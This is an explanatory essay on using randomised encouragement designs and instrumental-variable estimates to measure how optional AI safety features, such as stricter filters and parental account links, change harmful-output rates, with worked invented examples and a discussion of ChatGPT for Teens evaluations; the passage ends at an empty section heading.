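# Estimating what a safety feature does to harmful AI outputs when its use is encouraged at random across deployments

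## A safety feature that is offered at random and used by only some

An encouragement design is a randomised experiment in which the experimenter randomly chooses which participants to offer a treatment and lets them decide whether to accept. Researchers use it when they want to know what a treatment does but can't force anyone to have it. With a deployed AI model, the treatment may be an optional safety feature, such as a stricter content filter or a link between a teenager's account and a parent's. The developer encourages a random half of its users to switch the feature on, records who does so, and counts how many users in each half receive harmful outputs. Under assumptions that need some care, the developer can use these records to estimate the feature's effect on the people whom the encouragement persuaded to use it.

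Without the random offer, the developer can only compare users who chose the feature with users who didn't. Someone who turns on a strict filter may be a cautious person who would seldom have met a harmful output anyway, or may have had a bad experience recently and be at higher risk than most. The comparison therefore mixes the filter's effect with differences between the people who wanted it and those who didn't, and the developer can't be sure whether this makes the filter look better or worse than it is. Adjusting for age or hours of use corrects only for recorded differences, which don't include things like a parent's worry.

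Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes people choosing their own treatment as the starting point of economists' approach to cause and effect. Statisticians started instead from field trials, in which experimenters assigned fertiliser to plots of land. In his example, adapted from a 1951 paper by Roy, people can either hunt or fish. If each person chooses whichever brings them the larger catch, the difference between the hunters' average catch and the fishermen's is a poor guide to how switching would change anyone's catch.

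### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, has a compulsory part and an optional part. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. These users automatically get safeguards on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders, along with reminders to take breaks. They also get a Study Mode that offers guiding questions in place of answers, but it is off unless someone turns it on.

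Parental oversight, by contrast, depends on the choices of two people. According to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, a parent has to send an invitation by email or text message, and the teenager has to accept it (the teenager can also start the process). The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or receive a notification if the teenager discusses self-harm, only after the accounts are linked. Families who link accounts therefore probably differ from those who don't.

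On 7 October 2026, the US advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s in its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which tested whether the protections work. The institute ran a set of prompts on teen test accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It says the testing used more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted. On more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no parental alert. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

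OpenAI disputes this. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argues that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, gives further detail: OpenAI says that linking two accounts can take several hours, and that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. (Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, among other companies whose products it evaluates, which makes it an odd candidate for a hostile witness.)

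Even if everyone here has the facts right, the effect of the protections on actual teenagers would still be unknown. A prompt test measures the failure rate on prompts the tester chose. The rate among real users also depends on how many of them type such things, how they word them, and what they do after a refusal. Some will rephrase, and some will open an account with an adult's birth date. The institute's own adult-registered test accounts never moved to the teen version, even after the testers gave their age as 13. Test accounts also don't have a parent who reads an alert and intervenes.

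OpenAI's hotline figure comes from real users, but a rise in hotline displays could mean better detection, more accounts identified as under 18, or more teenagers in distress. Fried reports no randomised comparison for this figure.

The institute calls the launch "a natural experiment", which is fair for ChatGPT's replies to a fixed set of prompts but not for changes in the harm that reaches users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of research standards from 2026, makes the same general distinction between benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed test set, and trials that randomise people. A simple trial of parent-linked accounts could send a reminder about linking to a random half of eligible families and then follow the teenagers in both halves. The compulsory features would need a separate randomisation. The institute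 notes that OpenAI brought the features to teen accounts gradually, and it could have randomised the order in which accounts received them.

### Potential outcomes and four types of user

Let Z be 1 if the lottery assigns a user to encouragement (a prompt, an offer or a preset). Let D (adoption) be 1 if the user has the safety feature on, under a rule that the developer fixes before the study. Let Y be 1 if the user receives at least one output judged harmful during the study period. Each variable is 0 otherwise. A group's harmful-output rate is its average Y, expressed as a percentage, and effects on that rate are in percentage points.

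For each user, Y(1) is the outcome that would occur with the feature on, and Y(0) is the outcome that would occur with it off. The effect of the feature on that user is Y(1) − Y(0). We can't observe both outcomes for the same user, because a user either has the feature or doesn't. Similarly, D(1) is whether the user would adopt the feature if encouraged, and D(0) is whether the same user would adopt it if not encouraged.

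Those last two values sort users into four types. A complier adopts only if encouraged, so D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0. An always-taker adopts whether or not they are encouraged, and a never-taker doesn't adopt either way. A defier adopts only if *not* encouraged, as when a pop-up recommending the filter puts off someone who was about to turn it on. A user's type can change with the encouragement, since someone who ignores a banner might respond to an email. The developer can't observe types directly, because an encouraged user with the feature on could be a complier or an always-taker.

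The developer can measure two differences between the encouraged users and the rest. The intention-to-treat effect (ITT) is the difference in the harmful-output rate, counting all users whether or not they adopted the feature. The first stage, written π, is the difference in the adoption rate. The goal is to estimate the local average treatment effect (LATE), which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among compliers.

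### Why the LATE is a ratio

The term "local average treatment effect" and the main theorem come from *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). One of its examples was the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which Angrist had used to study how military service affects later earnings. A low lottery number made a man more likely to serve but did not determine whether he did. Economists call the lottery an instrumental variable, a source of variation in the treatment that is unrelated to who the person is. The estimate applies to men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one. A companion paper, *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993), was published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1996 and became the standard statement of the assumptions. Encouragement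 designs are older, and Imbens credits work by Zelen from 1979 onwards.

The theorem rests on five assumptions. *Two-stage Least Squares with Clustered Data under the Local Average Treatment Effect* (Zhao, Ding and Li, 2026) restates them for users who come in groups. Independence means that encouragement is assigned independently of users' potential outcomes and of how they would respond to encouragement. Overlap means every user has some chance of being encouraged and some chance of not being encouraged. Relevance means encouragement changes the adoption rate. The exclusion restriction means encouragement affects the outcome only through adoption. Monotonicity means there are no defiers.

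Independence and overlap hold if the lottery is run properly, and relevance can be checked in the adoption records. The exclusion restriction and monotonicity need an argument about the particular product, because the lottery does not guarantee them. The notation also relies on the assumption that one user's adoption does not affect other users' outcomes.

The derivation is short. By the exclusion restriction, a user's outcome depends on adoption alone, so

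Y = Y(0) + D × (Y(1) − Y(0)).

For encouraged users D is D(1), and for the others it is D(0). By independence, the two groups have the same average Y(0) and the same mix of types. Subtract one group's average outcome from the other's and the Y(0) terms cancel:

ITT = average of (D(1) − D(0)) × (Y(1) − Y(0)).

Now D(1) − D(0) equals 1 for a complier, 0 for an always-taker or a never-taker, and −1 for a defier. Always-takers and never-takers therefore drop out, leaving

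ITT = (share of compliers × average effect on compliers) − (share of defiers × average effect on defiers).

The minus sign is the trouble. Imbens and Angrist point out that the two terms can cancel even when the treatment works for everybody. If 12% of users are compliers for whom the filter cuts harm by 4 points, and 6% are defiers for whom it cuts harm by 8, the ITT is exactly zero. Monotonicity removes the second term. It also turns the first stage, which in general is the share of compliers minus the share of defiers, into the share of compliers. Dividing by it gives

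LATE = ITT / π.

Relevance ensures that π is not zero, so we can divide by it. The ITT averages the compliers' benefit over everyone in the study, and dividing by π recovers the average benefit among compliers.

### Cluster A

A deployment cluster is a group of users who share a setting, such as an app, a company customer or a school. Cluster A is an invented consumer chat app with 60,000 users. The developer encourages 30,000 of them, picked at random, to turn on a stricter filter, so the encouraged share e is one half. Of the encouraged users, 10% adopt the filter, and none of the others do. The harmful-output rate is 7.6% among encouraged users and 8.0% among the rest.

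The ITT is 7.6 − 8.0 = −0.4 points. The first stage is 10 points, or 0.10 as a proportion, so the LATE is −0.4 / 0.10 = −4 points.

Since the data are invented, it is possible to lift the lid and look at the types directly.

| Type | Users in each half | Harmed, not encouraged | Harmed, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 3,000 | 180 (6%) | 60 (2%) |
| Never-takers | 27,000 | 2,220 (8.2%) | 2,220 (8.2%) |
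| All | 30,000 | 2,400 (8.0%) | 2,280 (7.6%) |

The whole difference between the halves is 120 users, and all 120 are compliers. Spread over 3,000 compliers, that is 4 points.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters within the encouraged half overstates the filter's effect in this app. The adopters have a harm rate of 2% and the non-adopters 8.2%, a difference of 6.2 points. About 2.2 points of that difference comes from the compliers being more careful users than the never-takers, since their rate would have been 6% even without the filter. Comparing the adopters with the entire unencouraged half has a similar problem and gives a reduction of 6.0 points. If the compliers had been riskier than the never-takers, these comparisons would have understated the filter's effect and could have shown no benefit from a filter that worked.

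The developer can't tell which people in the unencouraged half are compliers, but can work out the 6% by subtraction. In the encouraged half, the never-takers are those who declined the feature, and 2,220 of them encountered a harmful output. Because encouragement was assigned at random, the unencouraged half should also contain about 27,000 never-takers, and under the exclusion restriction about 2,220 of them encountered one too. Subtracting these from the 2,400 people in the unencouraged half who encountered a harmful output leaves about 180 of the 3,000 compliers, or 6%.

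In cluster A, nobody adopts the filter without encouragement, so there are no always-takers or defiers, and monotonicity holds without further argument. Every adopter is a complier, and the −4 points is the average effect on everyone who used the filter. Those adopters are only a tenth of the app's users, and we can't tell from the data what the filter would do for the other nine tenths, who had the chance to use it and declined. The ITT of −0.4 measures how much harm the encouragement itself prevented, given how few people acted on it, which is often useful to know.

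### A feature that starts out switched on

Many developers would rather turn a safety feature on by default and let users turn it off. The algebra doesn't change, but Z is now 1 for users whose accounts start with the feature on. D is still whether they have it on under the study's rule. Compliers keep whichever setting they start with. Never-takers turn the feature off if it starts on, always-takers turn it on if it starts off, and defiers would change the setting in either case. Imbens and Angrist discuss this case as a randomised trial in which some patients don't follow their assignment, and they find monotonicity plausible there if the patients themselves decide whether to follow it.

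Suppose another invented app turns the filter on by default for a random half of its users. In that half, 70% keep it on, while 5% of the other half turn it on themselves, so the first stage is 65 percentage points. If the harmful-output rate is 1.3 percentage points lower in the default-on half, the LATE is −1.3 / 0.65 = −2 percentage points.

Dropping the 30% who switched the filter off would reintroduce selection bias, even though they never really received the treatment. The people who turn off a filter may be those who keep running into it, and without them the preset half is no longer comparable to the other half.

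A prompt and a preset can also lead to different estimates of the same filter's effect in the same app, even when both estimates are correct. With a prompt, only the few people willing to act on it start using the filter. A preset also turns it on for the many who never open the settings page, and they may benefit more or less on average.

### Uses with AI so far

Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI tools, mostly to find out whether the tools are useful. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot, and 17.1% of them used it. Among patients who use the chatbot when offered it, the researchers estimate that use raised the likelihood of diagnostic testing by 16.1 points and lowered the likelihood of a repeat visit within two weeks by 7 points. These effects are about five times the corresponding ITTs because the method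 divides the ITTs by a small first stage. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar analysis at the Chinese company Alibaba, with customer service agents' random access to an AI assistant as the instrument for their use of it.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) comes a little closer to safety. It proposes randomising the opening message or the AI's policy and using that assignment as an instrument for some feature of the conversation that follows, such as its incivility. But incivility there is D, the variable whose effect is being estimated, whereas a study of a safety feature would treat bad behaviour by the model as the outcome.

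Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 turned up no study that uses random encouragement to estimate how a safety feature affects harmful outputs. The searches were narrow, and a developer could have run such an experiment without publishing it. Some features would certainly suit one, such as the tool in *Safety Nudges* (2026). It has a second language model check a chatbot conversation and warn the user about risks, and the user can pause the checking or adjust its sensitivity at any time. Comparing people who leave it running with people who pause it would be subject to self-selection, and randomly encouraging users to keep it on would be a way around that problem.

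## Choosing the clusters, the encouragement and the level of randomisation

### Encourage or withhold

A developer that wants to know what a safety feature does should first ask whether it needs an encouragement design. It could turn the feature on for a random half of users, turn it off for the rest, and lock the setting. The difference in harm between the halves would then estimate the average effect across all users. Or it could make the feature available to only one half and let those users choose whether to use it.

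Both designs deny half the users a protection they might want. That may be tolerable for a feature that hasn't launched, since nobody has it yet and the developer doesn't know whether it works. Taking self-harm alerts away from a random half of the families who already use them is much harder to defend. Encouragement avoids the problem because everyone can switch the feature on at any time, and only the reminders are assigned at random.

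Companies also have commercial reasons not to withhold a feature from some users. Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* describes several (an A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product). The feature may already be in everyone's app, users may share it with friends, or an advertising campaign may send people looking for something that half of them can't find. In such cases, Spotify can switch the feature on for everyone and show a random group a banner for it on the home page.

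The drawback is that the estimate describes fewer people. In a hypothetical app, for example, 5% of users turn on the filter unprompted and 15% do so if prompted.

| Design | One half | Other half | Whom the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Filter on | Filter off | All users |
| Optional access | Filter available, with a prompt | No filter | The 15% who adopt if prompted |
| Encouragement | Filter available, with a prompt | Filter available, no prompt | The 10% who adopt only if prompted |

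Neither optional access nor encouragement measures the filter's effect on the 85% of users who decline it even after a prompt. A developer considering making the filter compulsory needs to know that effect, and measuring it would require forcing the filter on some users, perhaps a small group for a short time. Encouragement also misses the 5% who would have found the filter by themselves, and they may well be the users most at risk.

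Spotify acknowledges this limit but suggests that a feature's total impact is the LATE multiplied by the share of users who use it. This is correct only if always-takers benefit as much as compliers. If the filter cuts harm among compliers by 4 points and 15% of users have it on, this calculation gives a total impact of 0.6 points. If a third of those users are always-takers who get nothing from the filter, the true figure is 0.4 points.

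### The form of the encouragement

An encouragement has to change how many people use the feature without changing their behaviour in any other way, and Spotify warns that these two requirements conflict. A full-screen warning that chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice would probably get more people to turn on a filter than a line in a menu. But it might also make people more careful when the filter is off, which would break the exclusion restriction. A plainer message, such as "You can turn on a stricter filter here", is safer.

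A banner is the least intrusive option. Most people will ignore it, so it probably has few side effects and a small first stage. A prompt during account setup should have a larger first stage because people are already choosing settings, but it only reaches new users. The developer can also interrupt existing users with the prompt, but that makes it more like the full-screen warning.

A preselected option, where the setup screen shows the filter already ticked, is likely to be stronger still, because people who click through without reading will also get the filter. Some of them won't know they have it and may mistake its refusals for faults in the product. If they switch to another chatbot, the harmful outputs they get there won't appear in the developer's records.

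An administrator at a company or school can often turn the filter on for everybody, so one email to that person can get it turned on for hundreds of users at once. The email may also prompt the administrator to do other things, like circulating a memo on what not to type into a chatbot. Since each deployment's administrator either gets the email or doesn't, choosing this encouragement largely means randomising by deployment.

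If the developer isn't sure which form of encouragement to use, it can try a few on small random groups and compare uptake. It should use the same form in every cluster if it can, because a banner and a preset have different compliers, which would make the clusters' estimates harder to compare.

### What counts as a cluster

Members of a cluster should share the factors that drive whether they use the safety feature and how much it helps. For a deployed AI model, a cluster could be an app, a corporate customer, an industry or a country. The closest precedent for this choice and much of the rest of the design is a study of an office assistant.

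Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report an experiment on 7,137 workers in 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. The treatment was a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside email, video meetings and documents. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time, so most employees would have gone without one anyway. Participating firms agreed to allocate at least 50 of their licences at random and to recruit at least twice as many workers as there were licences to allocate. Each firm held its own lottery, so every firm had some workers with Copilot and some without. The smallest firm contributed 68 workers, and some contributed more than 500.

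Workers who received a licence could choose whether to use it. Over 90% of them used Copilot at least once in six months, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while industry explained only 4.5% and eight measures of how workers had spent their time before the study explained 11.8%. The researchers suspect that training and management account for much of the difference between firms, though they couldn't observe either.

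There is a good argument for treating each customer as a cluster. If a developer grouped its customers by industry, a bank that trains its staff to use a feature would be in the same cluster as a bank that never mentions it.

Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than they would have without it (the ITT estimate), against an average of 11.7 hours before the study. Dillon and colleagues then used the lottery as an instrument for regular use, which they defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This cut-off can bias the estimate, since lighter use may save time too. Among workers who became regular users because of the licence, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 suggests that this group made up about 36% of workers. Both estimates compare each worker's change over time with the changes among colleagues at the same firm.

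This trial isn't a perfect match for a safety study. It tested optional access to Copilot, which firms withheld from the control group, although some of those workers got licences anyway. The researchers had activity logs but couldn't see what anybody wrote, so they could count hours but not judge whether an output was harmful.

After deciding what a cluster is, the developer has to identify the clusters in its records. Microsoft's experimentation team often has to do this for "tenants", its word for customer organisations and similar groups that share an installation of a product. The checklist in *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* includes questions about users with no tenant recorded, users who belong to several tenants, and tenants with only one user. A cluster with only one user can't be used for comparisons within clusters.

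The developer should also assign users to clusters using records from before the lottery. If it groups users by something that the encouragement can change, such as their subscription at the end of the study, the encouraged and unencouraged groups are no longer comparable. Where a customer runs several products on the same model, such as a homework helper and a companion chatbot, the product is probably a better cluster than the customer.

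### Users or whole deployments

The developer can randomise which users within each deployment get the prompt, as in the Copilot study, or randomise whole deployments, so that either everyone at a school gets it or nobody does.

Randomising users is usually better. Each deployment becomes an experiment of its own, in which the two halves share the same product, managers and news. It also gives the developer far more to work with. If 500,000 users belong to tenants of about 100 people each, a lottery among tenants has only 5,000 entries. In Microsoft's research, tests that randomised tenants could only detect effects at least ten times as large as those that tests randomising users could detect. Adjusting for each tenant's behaviour before the test and capping extreme values helped a great deal, but didn't close the gap. (Capping would do nothing for a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a user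 met a harmful output.)

Sometimes the developer can only randomise whole organisations. Customers may insist that all their staff see the same product, and an email to an administrator can't encourage only half a company. Conversations between users are another reason to randomise whole groups. If a pupil who gets the prompt tells a friend how to turn on the filter, the friend's adoption no longer depends only on the friend's own assignment. Randomising whole schools makes such conversations part of the effect the study measures, provided they stay within each school.

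A lottery among users can also miss effects that need everyone to take part. The median worker in the Copilot study had only one close colleague with access to Copilot. The licence had no clear effect on the time workers spent in meetings, and Dillon and colleagues suggest that this is partly because changing a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. They looked for larger effects among workers with more licensed colleagues and found no significant difference, but even in that group only 37% of colleagues had Copilot on average. Similarly, a filter that reduces harm partly by stopping pupils from sharing prompts that get past the safeguards could look weak in a study where half of the pupils don't have it.

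One compromise is to randomise classes within a school or teams within a company. Pupils talk mostly to their own classmates, so this limits how much the encouragement spreads between classes, and each school still has both encouraged and unencouraged pupils.

That mixture is essential for two-stage least squares with an indicator for every cluster (2SFE), which compares users only within their own cluster. Write Z̄ for the encouraged share in a user's cluster. The estimate is then

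2SFE = sum of (Z − Z̄) × Y / sum of (Z − Z̄) × D,

where both sums run over all users. If everyone at a school gets the prompt, then Z = 1 for each pupil and Z̄ = 1, so Z − Z̄ = 0. If nobody gets it, then Z and Z̄ are both 0 and the difference is again 0. When every school is of one sort or the other, both sums are zero and the estimate is 0/0. The cluster indicators have absorbed the encouragement, because anyone who knows a pupil's school already knows whether the pupil got the prompt. Zhao and colleagues give cluster-randomised experiments as a notable case where 2SFE is unavailable.

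The developer can still compute pooled 2SLS, which leaves out the indicators, but it compares all the encouraged schools with all the others, however different they are.

### Pairing deployments

A better remedy is to pair similar deployments first, then encourage one in each pair at random and treat the pair as the cluster. If two schools of equal size form a pair, Z̄ is one half and Z − Z̄ is +½ in one school and −½ in the other, so the sums are no longer automatically zero.

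*The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (Imai, King and Nall, 2009) describes a study of this kind on the Mexican health insurance programme Seguro Popular. Mexico had to introduce the programme in stages, partly because many local clinics did not yet meet federal standards. The government accepted random assignment in more than 100 of the country's 12,824 areas, each surrounding a clinic or hospital. The researchers paired these areas on demographics, poverty, education and health facilities. Within each pair, a random draw decided which area got the programme early, with money for its clinics and encouragement for families to enrol. Families in the other area could still enrol if they were willing to travel, so the control areas had always-takers.

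Pairing makes the calculation possible, but randomising between two schools is a much weaker experiment than randomising among pupils within one school. The difference in harm between the two schools combines the effect of the prompt with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Chance decides which school gets the prompt, and therefore whether those other differences raise or lower the estimate. They tend to cancel out over many pairs, but may not over one or two.

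Pairing deployments of different sizes can also bias the estimate of the average effect per user. Suppose a deployment with 9,000 users is paired with one that has 1,000, and the encouragement would cut harm by 1 point in the large deployment and have no effect in the small one. The average cut over all 10,000 users would be 0.9 points. But the large deployment has only an even chance of being encouraged, so the expected difference within the pair is a cut of 0.5 points. Imai and colleagues show that this bias disappears if the two deployments are the same size or the effect is the same in both.

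They also criticise the common practice of weighting a pair with n₁ and n₂ users by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) when averaging over pairs, and prefer to weight each pair by its total number of users. A regression with an indicator for every pair uses the weights they criticise. The pair with 9,000 and 1,000 users would get a weight of 900, while a pair with 5,000 users on each side would get 2,500, although both contain 10,000 people. The two methods agree if the developer matches on size. A very large customer with no match of similar size is best left out of the pairing, and the developer can randomise among that customer's users if the customer allows it.

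Researchers disagree about whether pairing is worthwhile. Imai and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible, and find large gains in precision even with three pairs. Microsoft's team tried it and advises against it because they lost more than half of their data. New tenants had no history and couldn't be paired, and when one tenant in a pair didn't appear during the test, the analysts had to drop its partner too.

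These findings are compatible, because business customers can leave before the analysis and Mexican health districts can't. Departures break up pairs, so a longer gap between pairing and analysis loses more of them. A developer with forty schools on annual contracts is closer to the Mexican case and should pair the schools, using records from just before the launch. A developer with thousands of small business customers would probably do better to randomise without pairs and adjust for each customer's earlier harm rate.

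### The encouraged share

If the developer randomises encouragement among users, it should encourage the same share of them in every cluster. Unequal shares can make an ineffective feature appear to have an effect. For example, two apps might each have 10,000 users and a filter that does nothing. In the first app, 8% of users encounter a harmful output and the developer encourages 80% of users to use the filter. In the second, 2% encounter a harmful output and the developer encourages only 20%.

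| | Encouraged users | Harmed | Other users | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First app | 8,000 | 640 | 2,000 | 160 |
| Second app | 2,000 | 40 | 8,000 | 160 |
| Both | 10,000 | 680 (6.8%) | 10,000 | 320 (3.2%) |

When the two apps are pooled, encouraged users show 3.6 points more harm, but only because most of them come from the riskier app. If the prompt raises adoption from zero to 10% in both apps, pooled 2SLS estimates that the filter, which has no effect, adds 3.6 / 0.10 = 36 points of harm among compliers. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of users encouraged differs between clusters, pooled 2SLS can give a non-zero estimate even if the LATE is zero in every cluster.

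2SFE avoids this error because it never compares the first app's users with the second's. People in a company will still pool the numbers on dashboards and in slides, but this does no harm if the same share of users is encouraged in every cluster. Z̄ is then the same in every cluster, so pooled 2SLS and 2SFE use identical sums and give the same estimate. Each cluster's weight in the overall average also then depends only on how many users it has and how many of them are compliers.

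Exactly equal shares have the small drawback of ruling out the test Zhao and colleagues propose for whether clusters differ. That test checks whether the pooled and 2SFE estimates differ, which they can't when the shares are equal. The developer has to compare the clusters' own estimates instead.

The best share to encourage is normally one half, because comparisons are most precise when the two groups are the same size. The variance of Z is e(1 − e), which is 0.25 at one half and 0.16 at 20% or 80%. If one customer will only let the developer prompt a fifth of its staff, the developer can use a fifth everywhere, or keep one half elsewhere and include cluster indicators in any pooled analysis.

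Tossing a coin for each user doesn't guarantee that exactly half of each cluster is encouraged. In an app with 60,000 users, the encouraged share will almost certainly be within a percentage point of one half. In a class of 20, six or fewer pupils, or fourteen or more, will be encouraged about one time in nine. Stratified assignment fixes this by having the developer shuffle each cluster's list of users and encourage the first half. For people who join later, the developer can group each cluster's newcomers into blocks of ten and encourage five at random from each block. *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Imperfect Compliance* (2021) shows how to draw conclusions about the LATE from such experiments using simple linear regressions.

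The developer can also pair individual users within a cluster, for example two people of similar age with similar past use, and encourage one of each pair. According to *Inference in Experiments with Matched Pairs and Imperfect Compliance* (2023), if the pairing uses all the background information available, the simple ratio of ITT to first stage is as precise in large samples as any estimator of the LATE can be. Pairing is attractive for a small school. In an app with 60,000 users, stratifying by age band and past use would get most of the benefit with less work.

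### What to fix before launch

The developer should settle the following in writing before the first prompt goes out.

- The date on which it freezes the list of eligible users and their clusters, and what it will do with people who belong to no cluster or to several.
- The encouraged share, the strata and the random seed. It should attach each assignment to the account, so that a person sees the same thing on a phone and a laptop.
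- The exact wording of the encouragement, the number of reminders, and a ban on any other promotion of the feature that would reach the two halves differently.
- The rule for counting someone as an adopter and the procedure for judging an output harmful, both identical for the two halves.
- The start and end dates, and what happens to the data of people who close their accounts in between.
- An agreement with each customer to keep to the lottery until the end. Two further firms signed up for the Copilot study and then didn't follow through with the randomisation, and five of the 66 left before the planned 24 weeks were up.
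- A dry run in which it divides users by the lottery but sends nothing. Adoption and harm should come out about equal in the two halves, and if they don't, something is wrong with the assignment or the logging.
- The main estimate, and the smallest effect that the study has a good chance of detecting.
- The results that would lead it to stop early, either because the feature is plainly protecting people and everyone should be urged to use it, or because it is making things worse.

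## Recording adoption and counting harmful outputs

The LATE estimate is the recorded difference in harmful outputs divided by the recorded difference in adoption. If recording errors are unrelated to anything else about the user, errors in the adoption record make the feature's effect look larger than it is, and errors in the harm record make it look smaller. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) proves this for yes-or-no variables like the ones used here. Errors in the record of who received the encouragement cause no bias, because they shrink the ITT and the first stage by the same factor, but they reduce precision.

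### What counts as adoption

The simplest rule counts as an adopter anyone who had the filter on at any time during the study, so no one recorded as a non-adopter ever had it on. But the rule treats someone who tries the filter for an afternoon the same as someone who keeps it on all term, so the average effect may look small.

A stricter rule would count users as adopters only if they had the filter on in at least half the weeks, the cut-off that Dillon and colleagues used for Copilot. In an invented 12-week study, encouragement leads 10% of users to keep the filter on for ten weeks, cutting their harmful-output rate by 4 points. It leads another 10% to keep it on for three weeks, cutting their rate by 1 point. None of these people would have used the filter without encouragement. The ITT is −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5 points.

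| How the developer records adoption | First stage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On at any time | 20 points | −2.5 points |
| On in at least half the weeks | 10 points | −5 points |
| Number of weeks on | 1.3 weeks | −0.38 points per week |

The first estimate is the correct average for everyone who used the filter because of the encouragement. The second is too high for everyone, since even the heavy users gained only 4 points. The ITT includes the light users' benefit, but the strict rule leaves them out of the first stage. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall 2016) shows that turning a graded treatment into a yes-or-no one can inflate estimates substantially in this way.

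The "on at any time" rule has the same problem. A user who would have had the filter on for one week anyway, but keeps it on for ten because of the reminders, counts as an always-taker under that rule, even though the reminders may have changed their outcomes. The developer should compare the number of weeks on in the two halves, as well as the share of users above the cut-off. Measuring adoption in weeks avoids the cut-off and estimates the average effect of an extra week, with more weight on users who gained more weeks.

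It is better to define adoption by whether the filter is on, and log blocks separately, than to count only users whose filter blocked something. Some people will stop asking for certain things once they know the filter is on, so they benefit without ever triggering it. In cluster A, the chat app where 3,000 of the 30,000 encouraged users adopt the filter, perhaps only 1,000 ever trigger it. Counting only those 1,000 as adopters would lower the first stage from 10 points to 3.3 and change the estimate from −4 to −12. The −12 would be right for those 1,000 people if the filter did nothing for the other 2,000.

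### Missing and false records of adoption

Suppose cluster A's log covers the phone app but not the website, so it records only 80% of the adoption that the encouragement caused. The first stage is then measured as 8 points instead of 10, and the estimate becomes −0.4 / 0.08 = −5 points instead of −4. In general, recording a fraction r of the adoption caused by encouragement multiplies the estimate by 1/r.

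False entries also lower Jiang and Ding's r, which is the share of adopters whom the log records correctly, plus the share of non-adopters whom it records correctly, minus 1. A log that records 85% of adopters and wrongly lists 5% of non-adopters also has an r of 0.85 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.80.

The bias can go the other way when the errors depend on the encouragement. If a click on the banner is recorded as adoption, and 5% of encouraged users click but never finish switching the filter on, the recorded first stage in cluster A is 15 points and the estimate shrinks to −2.7. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) notes more generally that such errors can make the estimate too large or too small.

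Economists have elaborate methods for this problem because they often rely on self-reported survey data. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment* (2015), for example, derives bounds on the LATE when the error rates are unknown. A developer can usually read the setting from its own servers each time the user sends a message, which is much easier.

### Features with several settings

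Many filters have more than one level, such as "standard" and "strict". If the developer records only "on" or "off", a message about the filter may also move people from standard to strict without the developer seeing the change. Suppose 10% of users go from off to on and their rate of harmful outputs falls by 4 points, while another 5% go from standard to strict and their rate falls by 2 points. The ITT is −0.5 points and the first stage is 10 percentage points, so the estimate is −5 points instead of −4.

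Nibbering, Oosterveen and Silva (2026), in *Instrumental variables with treatment clusters*, study the same difficulty with university courses that researchers group as "STEM" or "non-STEM". They show that the ratio is a proper weighted average of effects if the instrument moves people only between groups, not within them. The developer can partly check this by recording the exact setting. If a smaller share of encouraged than unencouraged users are on standard, the message must have moved some people off it. An equal share doesn't rule this out, since people moving from off to standard could offset those moving from standard to strict.

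The message should recommend a single setting. Estimating the effects of the standard and strict settings separately would require a second message, sent to a different random group.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An app with 60,000 users produces far more text than people can read, so an automated judge (usually a language model or a smaller classifier) has to do most of the reading. Let its sensitivity s be the share of users with a harmful output whom it flags, and its specificity c the share of other users whom it correctly leaves alone. Then

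recorded rate = s × true rate + (1 − c) × (1 − true rate).

If s and c are the same in both halves of the study, subtracting one half's recorded rate from the other's gives

recorded ITT = (s + c − 1) × true ITT.

With s = 0.80 and c = 0.99, the factor is 0.79. Cluster A's rates of 8.0% and 7.6% become 7.32% and 7.00%, and the LATE of −4 points becomes −3.16. This error is fairly benign because it doesn't reverse the sign of an effect or make a useless feature appear to have one.

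These error rates are per *user*, but developers normally measure a judge's errors per *output*, and a low error rate per output can become a high one per user. If a user receives 200 harmless outputs and the judge is right about each one 99% of the time, independently, the chance of no false alarm is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the judge would wrongly flag about seven in eight such users. To reach a specificity of 0.99 per user, it could make only about one false alarm in 20,000 outputs. A developer will probably need a second, more careful check on everything the judge flags.

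### When the feature changes what the judge can see

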